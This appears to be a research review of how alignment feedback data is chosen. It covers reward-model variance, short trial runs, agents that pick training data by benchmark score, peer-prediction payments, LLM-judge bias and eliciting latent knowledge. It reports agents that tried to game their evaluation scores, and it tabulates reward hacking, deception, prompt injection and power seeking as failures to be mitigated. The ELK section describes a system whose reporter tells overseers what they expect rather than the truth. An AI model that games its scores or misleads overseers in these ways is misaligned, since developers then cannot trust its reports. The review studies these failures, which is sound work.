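Multiplying the narrow model's rewards by a large constant would fix its slow training if gradients were exact, but with sampled answers it also multiplies the noise, and it didn't change the pattern in Razin and colleagues' preliminary experiments. The algorithm also matters. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which should undo uniform squeezing. If we do this to each model's rewards in the example, the narrow model starts about 1.2 times as fast as the wide one. The enormous gap in the second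 theorem is therefore less of a concern for developers who use GRPO.

### The experiments

Razin and colleagues tested their theory on Pythia-2.8B, using scores from the ArmoRM reward model in place of the true reward. They trained five reward models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The models differed in the share of prompts whose answers came from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback. A sixth model used ArmoRM's scores but shrank them by a factor of 1,000 on half of the prompts, which preserved every ranking. They trained the policy with RLOO, which resembles GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

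| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (the true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. More surprisingly, training on one of the trained reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself for the first couple of epochs. This advantage was brief, since two epochs in these experiments are one pass through the prompts. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models and could fall.

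ArmoRM's slow start comes partly from how Razin and colleagues put the rewards on a common scale. They rescaled each model's scores to have a variance of 1 over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. ArmoRM's reward variance is 0.256, so only about a quarter of its variation is between answers to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, which doesn't help the policy learn which answer to give.

They repeated the experiment in several other settings. The table shows how strongly each property of a reward model correlated with the gain in true reward after one epoch. The last column averages variance with accuracy on both kinds of answers.

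| Setting | Variance | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, UltraFeedback answers | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, SFT on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |

The main experiment gives the strongest evidence for variance, and the results of the other three are much less striking. Each correlation seems to be based on only six reward models, one of which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with slow training, so the negative correlations for accuracy don't show that accuracy usually hurts. The most consistent result is that variance and accuracy together predicted the gain better than either did alone.

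High variance doesn't guarantee a large gain in true reward. Among four public reward models used to train Pythia-1B, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest gain in its own score, 0.474. It was also the least accurate, and the true reward rose by only 0.108, compared with 0.148 to 0.176 for the other three. These runs lasted just two epochs, so even a short trial can expose a sufficiently inaccurate reward model.

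### Other evidence on accuracy

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already found in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the most accurate reward model need not produce the best policy. They trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied the reward models' accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps. On all three tasks, moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies.

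Reward variance may explain some of this, but not all of it. The reward models behind the best policies gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness, and less variable rewards for factuality. The evaluation was also imprecise, because the judges were other reward models with accuracies of 70% to 78%, about the same as the most accurate reward models under test.

A follow-up paper, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), identifies a second reason why wrong rewards can speed up training. Policy training favours answers that are already likely. In the three-answer example, training on the true reward would at first raise the number for B at a rate of 0.4 × 0.68 = 0.27 and the number for A at only 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.18, although A is better. If the best answer is rare enough, the policy can get stuck on a mediocre one for an arbitrarily long time. A reward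 model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score avoids this delay.

Shang and colleagues then trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They tested a measure of accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to do harm, such as misranking an answer that still scores below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with that gain stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Developers therefore can't yet replace trial runs with an accuracy test.

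Accuracy matters more directly when the reward is pass or fail. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a noisy checker by its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. If a checker passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.6, which is also the average gap in reward between correct and wrong answers. A more accurate checker widens this gap. In the paper's model, errors mainly slow learning while the difference is positive and reverse it when the difference is negative. The conflict between accuracy and separation therefore arises mostly with graded rewards, such as those learned from preference pairs.

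### Selecting feedback by a short run

Suppose a developer has two batches of preference labels and can keep only one. The developer trains a reward model on each batch, trains the policy briefly with each reward model, and keeps the batch that produced the larger gain. This procedure favours labels that lead to widely separated rewards, even if the developer measures the gain with the true reward.

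Separation partly reflects how obvious a difference is to the raters. Under the standard preference model from the start of this report, the gap between two rewards is the log-odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. If raters choose the friendlier of two answers 95% of the time, a reward model that fits their labels puts the answers log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 apart. If one answer contains a subtle factual error and raters choose the accurate answer only 60% of the time, the gap is log(0.60/0.40) = 0.4. A short trial could therefore favour feedback about tone over feedback about accuracy, even though the feedback about accuracy may teach something more important.

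This preference for speed is sometimes justified. Developers often train against a reward model for only a few epochs, and if the final run will be as short as the trial, the faster batch gives the better policy. The preference is a mistake when the developer uses a short trial to choose data for a much longer run.

### Why the length of the trial matters

The natural reply is that a longer trial exposes inaccurate feedback, because the true reward eventually stops rising or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this decline by using one large reward model as the true reward and training smaller ones on its labels. For reinforcement learning, they found that the gain in true reward follows

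R = d · (α − β · log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The gain first rises with d and then falls.

The constant α was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes, while β differed, so most of the difference between good and bad reward models appeared late. In an invented example, α is 1 for two reward models, and β is 0.4 for the better one and 0.5 for the worse one. At d = 1.5, the gains are 1.26 and 1.20, which a noisy trial might not distinguish. At d = 4.5, they are 1.79 and 1.12, and the gain from the worse model is past its peak. If the worse model also has a higher reward variance, it will reach d = 1.5 in fewer steps and could easily show the larger gain in a short trial.

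The same problem can affect DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this formula also fits DPO-type methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the true reward.

A short trial can also undervalue additional labels. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The natural logarithm of M is 6.9 for 1,000 comparisons and 11.5 for 100,000. Ignoring constant factors, a trial that stops at K = 5 would show no difference between the two datasets, but at K = 12 the larger one would give about 29% more gain.

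Researchers have seen similar distortions when they use short runs to tune other parts of training. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren, Liao et al., 2018) found that tuning the learning rate over as many as 100 steps made it several orders of magnitude too small. *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* (2021) argues that this bias mainly affects settings that change the speed of training rather than its final result. That is only partly reassuring here, because the choice of feedback changes both.

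Small trials can still work well. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that 23 mixtures of pre-training data ranked in much the same order whether a small model was trained on them with a very low learning rate or with fully tuned settings. But pre-training minimises the prediction error directly, so there is no imperfect reward for the model to exploit later.

For feedback data, a developer should ideally run the trial for as long as the planned training and check the true reward at several points. If this takes too much compute, the developer can compare policies at the same KL divergence instead of after the same number of steps, which removes much of the advantage of speed. A developer can also fit a curve to each run and estimate its ceiling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) recommends prioritizing a higher ceiling over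 efficiency, since a slower run can overtake one with promising early gains.

Best-of-N sampling is another check that takes little compute. The policy writes N answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest, so only the ranking matters. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. In the three-answer example with N = 4, the answers selected by the narrow model have an average true reward of 0.87 and those selected by the wide model have 0.57, the opposite of the models' order in a short training run. Best-of-N can't show how a reward model will behave once training has moved the policy far from its starting point, so it can't replace a long trial.

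## AI agents that choose alignment data by benchmark score

AI agents can now run the keep-or-drop loop and devise the training data and methods they test. A team of agents can make hundreds of attempts, but the best score is partly luck. If 150 equally good methods were scored with random errors that had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top method would look about 8 points better than it was. The agents could also find data that raises the score only by exploiting the quirks of one benchmark.

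Three Anthropic studies from 2026 tested agents' results on benchmarks the agents hadn't used to select data. The improvements mostly held up, which makes these studies some of the best evidence for selecting data by its effect.

### From one bad answer to a training set

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe an agent that starts from a single example of unsafe behaviour, such as a model abandoning a correct answer because the user objects. It works as follows:

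1. A language model describes what went wrong and forms a hypothesis about the kind of request that triggers the failure.
2. The agent proposes further hypotheses, each at most two changes away from an existing one. For each hypothesis, it generates 20 requests that should trigger the failure and 20 similar but harmless ones. It uses the target model's results on earlier hypotheses to decide what to propose next.
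3. It puts 70% of the data into a training set, 20% into a validation set and 10% into a final test set. The training and validation requests come from the same hypotheses, while the test requests come from clearly different ones.
4. A second agent decides how much weight to give each hypothesis and how much ordinary training data to mix in. It fine-tunes the model, reads the validation results, and adjusts the weights and training settings for the next round.

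The second agent aims for a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on capability benchmarks, with as few overcautious answers to harmless requests as possible. The harmless requests are needed because a model could otherwise avoid complying with harmful requests by refusing everything. For each type of failure, the agent chooses among 50 to 60 whole categories of requests, which gives it far less opportunity to fit noise in the validation set than judging every example separately would.

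For Qwen-2.5-7B, the method lowered the failure rate on an outside sycophancy benchmark from 68% to 42% and raised the score on an outside test of political neutrality from 45.7% to 70.4%. Scores on two capability benchmarks barely changed.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They generated ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the 10% that drew the worst answers from the model, and corrected those answers. The model trained on the corrected answers still failed on 12.7% of the test requests. So training on the model's worst failures wasn't enough, although the two methods also generated their prompts differently.

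The agent did less well with Llama-3.1-8B, which easily lost its general abilities during fine-tuning. To prevent this, the agent devoted 85% of the training mix to ordinary data, and the sycophancy failure rate fell by only a little over 2%.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), gave agents a problem in which many of the training labels were wrong. A weak model labels preference pairs, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the strong model to do as well as it would have with trusted labels. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

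PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy when trained on the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy when trained on trusted labels. If these were 60%, 70% and 80%, the PGR would be 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The agents never saw the trusted labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this unlimited scoring effectively turned the test set into a validation set, so 0.97 is probably too high.

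Some agents selected or adjusted data by how easy it was to learn. One kept half of the examples, mainly favouring those whose weak labels were easy to predict from the strong model's internal representations, and reached a PGR of 0.75. Another measured how much the loss on each example fell during training and made the labels less certain for the 40% whose loss fell least. It reached 0.62. Both methods did far better than the human researchers' best, so ease of learning was apparently a good guide to correctness here.

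The reason may be that the teacher's mistakes followed no easily learned pattern, such as a consistent preference for longer answers.

Results on other tasks are more informative than the headline score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made the model worse on code. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code. The researchers allowed some retuning for the new tasks but no changes to the methods.

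A trial on a production model was less successful. Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be right and trains on corrected labels. It reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment but added only 0.5 points on Sonnet 4, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they measured the model's initial preferences too crudely. They also tested only one method, so others might have transferred better.

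### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the loop to ten kinds of failure. For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read a survey of published methods and the other agents' results, then wrote a program that built a dataset and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agent then received the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours.

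The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but couldn't see the questions. They also weren't allowed to train on benchmark data or on answers from Claude or any larger model. In this study and the April one, some agents tried to game the score, and the researchers excluded the attempts they found.

For each benchmark, the gap closed is (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these figures, so they couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

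The table shows the best result for each failure on the target benchmarks, along with the withheld test that the agents never saw.

| Failure | Gap closed on target benchmarks | Withheld test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed goal) | 96% | Ethical choices in text adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | New situations that encourage lying |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
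| Jailbreaks | 67% | A different family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Questions about a different regulation |
| Power seeking | 41% | Different games from the same benchmark |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Conversations built on false assumptions |

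On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six proposals from experienced safety researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison favours the agents because each run's figure is the best of many attempts, whereas the researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't test or revise it. The best human proposal closed 68%, which leaves an average of about 10% for the other five. The result is good evidence that many attempts beat a single careful one, but it doesn't show how the researchers would have done with the same feedback.

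### Do the gains transfer?

A withheld benchmark helps with both problems that come with many attempts. A lucky score on one test shouldn't recur on another, and a method that exploits a quirk of the first test should fail on the second unless it has the same quirk. For all ten failures, the method that did best on the target benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the withheld one. If each method had an even chance of scoring higher than the untrained model, all ten would do so about once in a thousand tries.

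The withheld tests measured the same kind of failure as the target benchmarks, and for power seeking and privacy they were unseen parts of a benchmark already used for selection. Passing them shows that a method works beyond the questions used to choose it, but it may still fail in very different situations.

Checking a single withheld test can also fail to reveal that a method is narrow. Chen and colleagues ran one team of agents on prompt injection with only one target benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two of the usual target benchmarks. It closed 69.4% on the withheld test, so a developer who checked only that test would have thought the method was general.

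A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave similar results. Three teams each used a different benchmark for selection, and each team improved on its own benchmark. When the researchers tested each team's winner on three other benchmarks, the average change in score was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the transfer in the main experiment therefore seems to come from selecting on several different benchmarks at once.

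The most demanding test used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test. A judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The researchers didn't use Petri to choose any of the methods in the main experiment. Models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

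The improvement varied a lot. In three-turn conversations, the prompt injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to a perfect score. The deception score fell from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the way, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the target benchmarks.

Higher benchmark scores also predicted little further improvement beyond a certain point. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues ranked every method that had passed the capability checks and improved all the target benchmarks, then ran Petri on four of those methods.

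| Position among the ranked methods | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middle method was about as good as the winner in both cases. The worst deception method made the model more deceptive in the audit, even though it slightly improved every target benchmark. A developer can therefore use these benchmarks to reject poor methods, but probably shouldn't pay much attention to small differences near the top. With only four methods per failure, it isn't clear whether the gains level off or become too small to detect.

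The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used. For four of the ten failures, the larger model came from a different family, which is better evidence of transfer than success on a larger version of the same model. For power seeking, for example, agents developed the method on a 3B Llama model, and it also worked on a 14B Phi model.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier claim that each model needs its own preference pairs, because most of the methods generate training answers with the model they are training. The larger model therefore probably learned from new answers. The recipe for making the data transferred, but the experiment doesn't show whether the original examples would have.

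### Which data worked

The best deception method trained the model on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples. The agent's program collected the model's own answers to neutral questions, then trained the model to give the same answers when the prompt added pressure, such as a promised tip for saying what the user wants to hear. Other examples came in matched pairs that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The model could learn from these to correct false statements without contradicting true ones. Another group trained it to keep following harmless formatting instructions.

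The best human proposal had the same central idea. This idea suits deception because the target benchmarks measure whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. But like Recall Rewrite, it leaves the model's mistaken beliefs in place.

Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 94% used templates, 88% used public datasets and 74% used the target model's own answers. These figures show what the agents preferred, not what caused the improvement. Methods that used more data generally didn't score higher, except in power seeking, where the highest-scoring tenth of methods used nearly twice as many examples as the lowest-scoring tenth. The study doesn't score individual examples, so it can't show which ones helped or whether the rejected ones had wrong labels.

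An experiment on sycophancy comes closer to isolating data selection. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with limits on what the agents could change.

| What the agents could change | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Only the choice of public data, with SFT | 6.0% |
| Any data, with SFT | 4.5% |
| Any data, with SFT and self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Data and method, without these limits | 26.4% |

The search in the first row is closest to the keep-or-drop loop, and it recovered less than a quarter of the unrestricted result. Self-distillation, which had also protected old knowledge when models learned new facts, made a much bigger difference than free choice of data. But the geometric mean makes data selection look weaker than it was. Choosing public data closed 41% of the gap on one benchmark but only 1.5% on another, which pulled down the combined score. Each row also comes from a single search.

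Data alone did much better in a different setting. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The best dataset had about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public sources.

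This is an impressive result for so little data, but it was measured with the same Petri audit that the agent used to select the data, so it needs a separate test. The early version had already received some supervised training with alignment data. The audit also covered only ten kinds of failure, while the released model was trained for many other goals.

Agents may be worse at improving a model broadly. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents small base models and one target benchmark at a time. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for versions of the same models that their developers had tuned to follow instructions. That result dates from March 2026, and newer agents would probably do better.

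### What the benchmarks leave out

An agent can raise safety scores while worsening something the developer doesn't measure. When Chen and colleagues ran the loop for a week on GLM-4-32B, a larger open model, the best acceptable submission scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests too often. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed this check. Without it, the loop would have kept the less helpful model. The researchers knew to look for excessive refusals, but they could have missed a less familiar side effect.

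Even the measured effects could be fairly large. In the main experiment, the winning methods lowered scores on a test of instruction following for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check allowed this because its samples were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. The retitled version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capability, where the original said "preserving".

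The new title also reflects a more basic limit, which is that agents can only select data against failures that somebody has already learned to measure. New or very rare failures may have no benchmark. A developer who used the loop to decide what to discard could then lose the data that prevents those failures without seeing any change in the score.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this problem is especially serious for alignment. Researchers can't safely deploy a dangerous model to find out whether it will misbehave, so they rely on proxies such as honesty tests and audits. Somebody must then judge what good results on those proxies imply, and that judgement can be wrong in ways that nobody notices. Bowkis and colleagues' concern about correlated errors also applies to the August study, in which Claude models acted as researcher,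 auditor and judge. Arcadia Impact, a research group that runs its own teams of agents, reports in *automated alignment runs are hard to study* that the score often doesn't capture what the researchers want.

The evidence of transfer stands despite these objections. For well-understood failures, an agent that selects on several different benchmarks can clearly find data and methods that work beyond those benchmarks. Developers could reasonably use such agents to generate candidates, then test the best few on new benchmarks and read samples of the data.

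The most important thing Chen and colleagues didn't test is whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents in the main experiment trained small models for about half an hour. A production model usually goes through much more reinforcement learning, which could weaken or remove the new behaviour. A developer could check this by including the selected data in the full training process and repeating the withheld tests at the end.

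## When the measure of improvement comes from the same source as the data

Withheld benchmarks can expose a narrow method because they come from a different source from the training data. For much of the feedback that shapes a model's behaviour, developers have no such outside test. The only validation labels they can get come from the raters who labelled the training data, or from a model trained on those raters' labels.

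### Paying for data by test score

The problem is clearest when people sell data, because sellers have a reason to exploit whatever measure sets their pay. In *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020) consider an analyst who buys datasets from several providers. If the analyst paid a flat fee, providers could invent or withhold data and still get paid. The analyst could instead pay according to how well a model trained on each provider's data does on a test set. But if the test set is biased, providers may earn more by biasing their data in the same direction, which makes the data less useful for other tasks.

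Their alternative needs no test set. It comes from a family of methods called peer prediction, which compare each person's report with other people's reports. Let θ be the unknown quantity that the analyst wants to learn, Dᵢ the data from provider i, and D₋ᵢ the data from everyone else. The provider's score is the logarithm of

PMI(Dᵢ, D₋ᵢ) = Σ p(θ|Dᵢ) · p(θ|D₋ᵢ) / p(θ), summed over all possible values of θ.

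The score is high when both datasets support the same value of θ, especially if that value seemed unlikely beforehand. The analyst then rescales the scores so that no payment is negative and the total stays within budget.

Suppose θ has two equally likely values, A and B, and one provider's data makes A 80% likely. The other providers' pooled data points to the true value 90% of the time, and the analyst is 90% confident in it. On average, the provider scores 0.12 for submitting the real data, 0.07 for doctoring it until A looks 95% likely, and zero for submitting uninformative data. Exaggerating lowers the average score because the penalty is too large when the other providers' data supports B.

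In general, the expected score when everyone is honest equals the mutual information between the datasets, a measure of how much each reveals about the other. A provider can't increase the mutual information by altering data, so if everyone else is honest, honesty is at least as good as any other strategy. Chen and colleagues also give conditions under which a provider earns strictly less for data that would lead the analyst to a different belief about θ.

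The guarantee has three main assumptions: the datasets are independent once θ is known, the analyst can work out what each dataset implies about θ, and nobody can submit twice under different names. A person with no data can still submit fake data and get paid, because payments are never negative.

Raters who share a bias violate the independence assumption. If they all favour long answers, their labels agree for a reason unrelated to quality. Chen and colleagues advise expanding θ to cover every such shared influence, but the analyst would then be paying raters partly for revealing their bias, and would still have to separate that bias from quality. Honesty here also means only that providers submit the data they have, so raters who label in a hurry and submit those labels unaltered count as honest.

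Providers can also collude. If two agree to submit fake data that makes A look 95% likely, each scores 0.59 every time, nearly five times the average for honest data.

Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make weaker assumptions in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*. They test whether each submission looks like a sample from the same population as everyone else's, which works for text and images as well as numbers. But if the other raters were hurried, a careful expert's labels would look like they came from a different population.

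Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, keep a validation set but hide it from the providers, since a provider who knew its contents could discard any data that didn't match it. They value a group of datasets by how much it raises the log-probability of the hidden data, then divide the credit using Shapley values or a similar average. They prove that honest submission is an equilibrium if the validation data depends on θ in the way everyone assumes.

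In the experiments, providers earned more for honest data than for duplicated, incomplete or corrupted data when the validation labels had little noise. With heavy noise, a provider could sometimes earn more by withholding half of the data or adding errors to it.

When there is no separate validation set, Sim and colleagues split each provider's data into a training part and a validation part, but never score providers on their own validation part. Otherwise, providers could raise their pay by making the two parts agree. A developer who splits one team's labels into training and validation sets breaks this rule. Hiding the validation set from the raters wouldn't help, because if they share a bias, their training labels will match the validation labels anyway.

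### How shared errors come to count as quality

None of this requires dishonesty. With ordinary feedback, the circle works as follows:

1. Developers can't write down exactly what makes an answer good, so the feedback has to define the target.
2. Some of the feedback is wrong, so developers keep what improves the model on a validation set.
3. The validation labels are also feedback. They come from the same raters, or from a reward model or LLM judge that learned from those raters.
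4. A training label that repeats an error in the validation labels therefore raises the score, while a label that corrects the error lowers it.

Shared errors matter more than scattered ones. Random errors mostly cancel out, as in the earlier test with flipped validation labels, while training pairs with the same bias as the validation set score higher because of it. Holding out data stops a model from succeeding by memorising particular examples, but it doesn't remove a bias shared by all the labels.

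This circularity can get worse over time if the model helps to label the validation set. In the earlier example, a developer had a one-parameter reward model and 100 correct labels, and could improve the model's validation score by deleting "shorter is better" pairs when hurried raters supplied the validation labels. If the current model supplies those labels instead, it also marks the longer answer as better in every pair. In each round, the developer drops a third of the remaining "shorter is better" pairs and retrains the model.

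| Round | "Shorter is better" pairs left | Probability for the longer answer | Loss on model-made labels | Loss on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 0.700 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.778 | 0.251 | 0.627 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 0.840 | 0.174 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 0.887 | 0.120 | 0.739 |

The measured loss falls by two thirds over three rounds, so the developer sees steady progress. But when judged against the correct labels, the model has become worse in every round. After ten rounds, the measured loss would be 0.007 and the true loss 1.48, even though every training label was correct from the start.

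The damage depends on how the model labels the pairs. If it marked the longer answer as better in only 70% of them, matching its own probability, no deletion would improve the score and the loop would keep all the data. The same would happen if the model started at 0.50 or 0.95 and labeled the pairs to match, so the loop couldn't correct a wrong starting probability either.

### LLM judges and their relatives

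Developers often use one language model to write training answers and the same model, or a close relative, to judge the model trained on them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this inflates scores. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, then fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the fine-tuned models against one another.

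For each pair of judges, the preference leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge's student 40%, the average for each student is 50% and the score is 20%.

| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
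| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama don't show that those judges were fair, because the measure only detects disagreement between two judges, and two with identical biases would also score zero. For the same reason, a high score doesn't show which judge is closer to the truth.

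Leakage was generally greater when the judge was more closely related to the model that wrote the training answers. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 23.6% when the same model wrote the answers and judged the students, 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series, and 2.8% when it came from another series by the same developer. Leakage also grew steadily with the share of training answers written by a model related to the judge, with no safe threshold.

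The result is less worrying for preference labels. The score fell to 5.2% when the large models only chose between pairs of answers and the students trained on those choices with DPO. Preference labels probably transmit less of a judge's style because they give the student no text of the judge's own to imitate.

Style seems to be a large part of the cause. Rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting lowered it to 9.8%. The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, so they weren't knowingly favouring them, but a small classifier could identify which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. A developer therefore can't rule out leakage by asking the judge whether it recognises the author.

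Later studies disagree about how serious the problem is. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that judges that handle images as well as text favoured their own outputs, and that Qwen-based judges favoured other Qwen-based models in nine of 12 pairings. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave similarly to them. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that early measurements did not separate bias from quality, since a judge's own answers may in fact be better.

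*CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong tendency for its frontier judges to grade models from their own families more leniently. Its model rankings changed little across grading methods, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge that agreed least with human annotators, was the only judge. Strong judges may have less of this bias, at least on questions about safety. That would fit Li and colleagues' finding that leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and higher on open-ended tasks such as writing.

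### When nobody can check the answer

In the cases so far, a careful person could eventually find out which label was right, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers cases in which nobody can. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after a series of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of those actions protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it while a tampered camera still shows it in place.

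The predictor can forecast the tampered video correctly, so it must somehow represent the tampering. The researchers want to train another component, the reporter, to use that information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People label the training answers, and two very different reporters could fit their labels:

- The **direct translator** gives the answer that the predictor's internal state implies.
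- The **human simulator** gives the answer that a person who watched the video would believe.

The simulator and the translator agree whenever people judge the situation correctly. When people make a mistake, only the simulator matches the label. If raters get 10 of 1,000 training labels wrong, a perfect simulator scores 100% and a perfect translator scores 99%. A validation set labelled by the same raters would also give the simulator a higher score, and the keep-or-drop loop would then discard true labels that contradict what the raters believe.

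Christiano and colleagues examine several ways to get better labels. Someone who planned the tampering could label the video, since they would know what had happened. AI assistants could also help people understand much more complicated plans. But a reporter could learn to simulate the better-informed person, and it would still miss tampering that relied on something neither people nor their assistants understood. The researchers conclude that better data isn't enough in the worst case, so the training method must favour the translator.

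This argument shows that human labels can't rule out a simulator, but not that training will produce one. According to the paper, it isn't obvious which of the two ordinary training would find.

They are more optimistic about occasional labelling errors, which they suggest addressing with influence functions. If the training method favoured the translator by default, a few wrong labels could tip the model towards the simulator, and those labels would have an unusually large influence on its behaviour. A developer could find them by checking their effect on questions where the two reporters disagree. Selecting data by its effect would then help remove the errors, but only because those questions separate the truth from what raters believe.

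The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one way to build such questions, using two situations with identical video. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so a reporter that gives different answers must be using something besides the video. That would be encouraging but inconclusive, because the reporter might be responding to an irrelevant difference between the situations.

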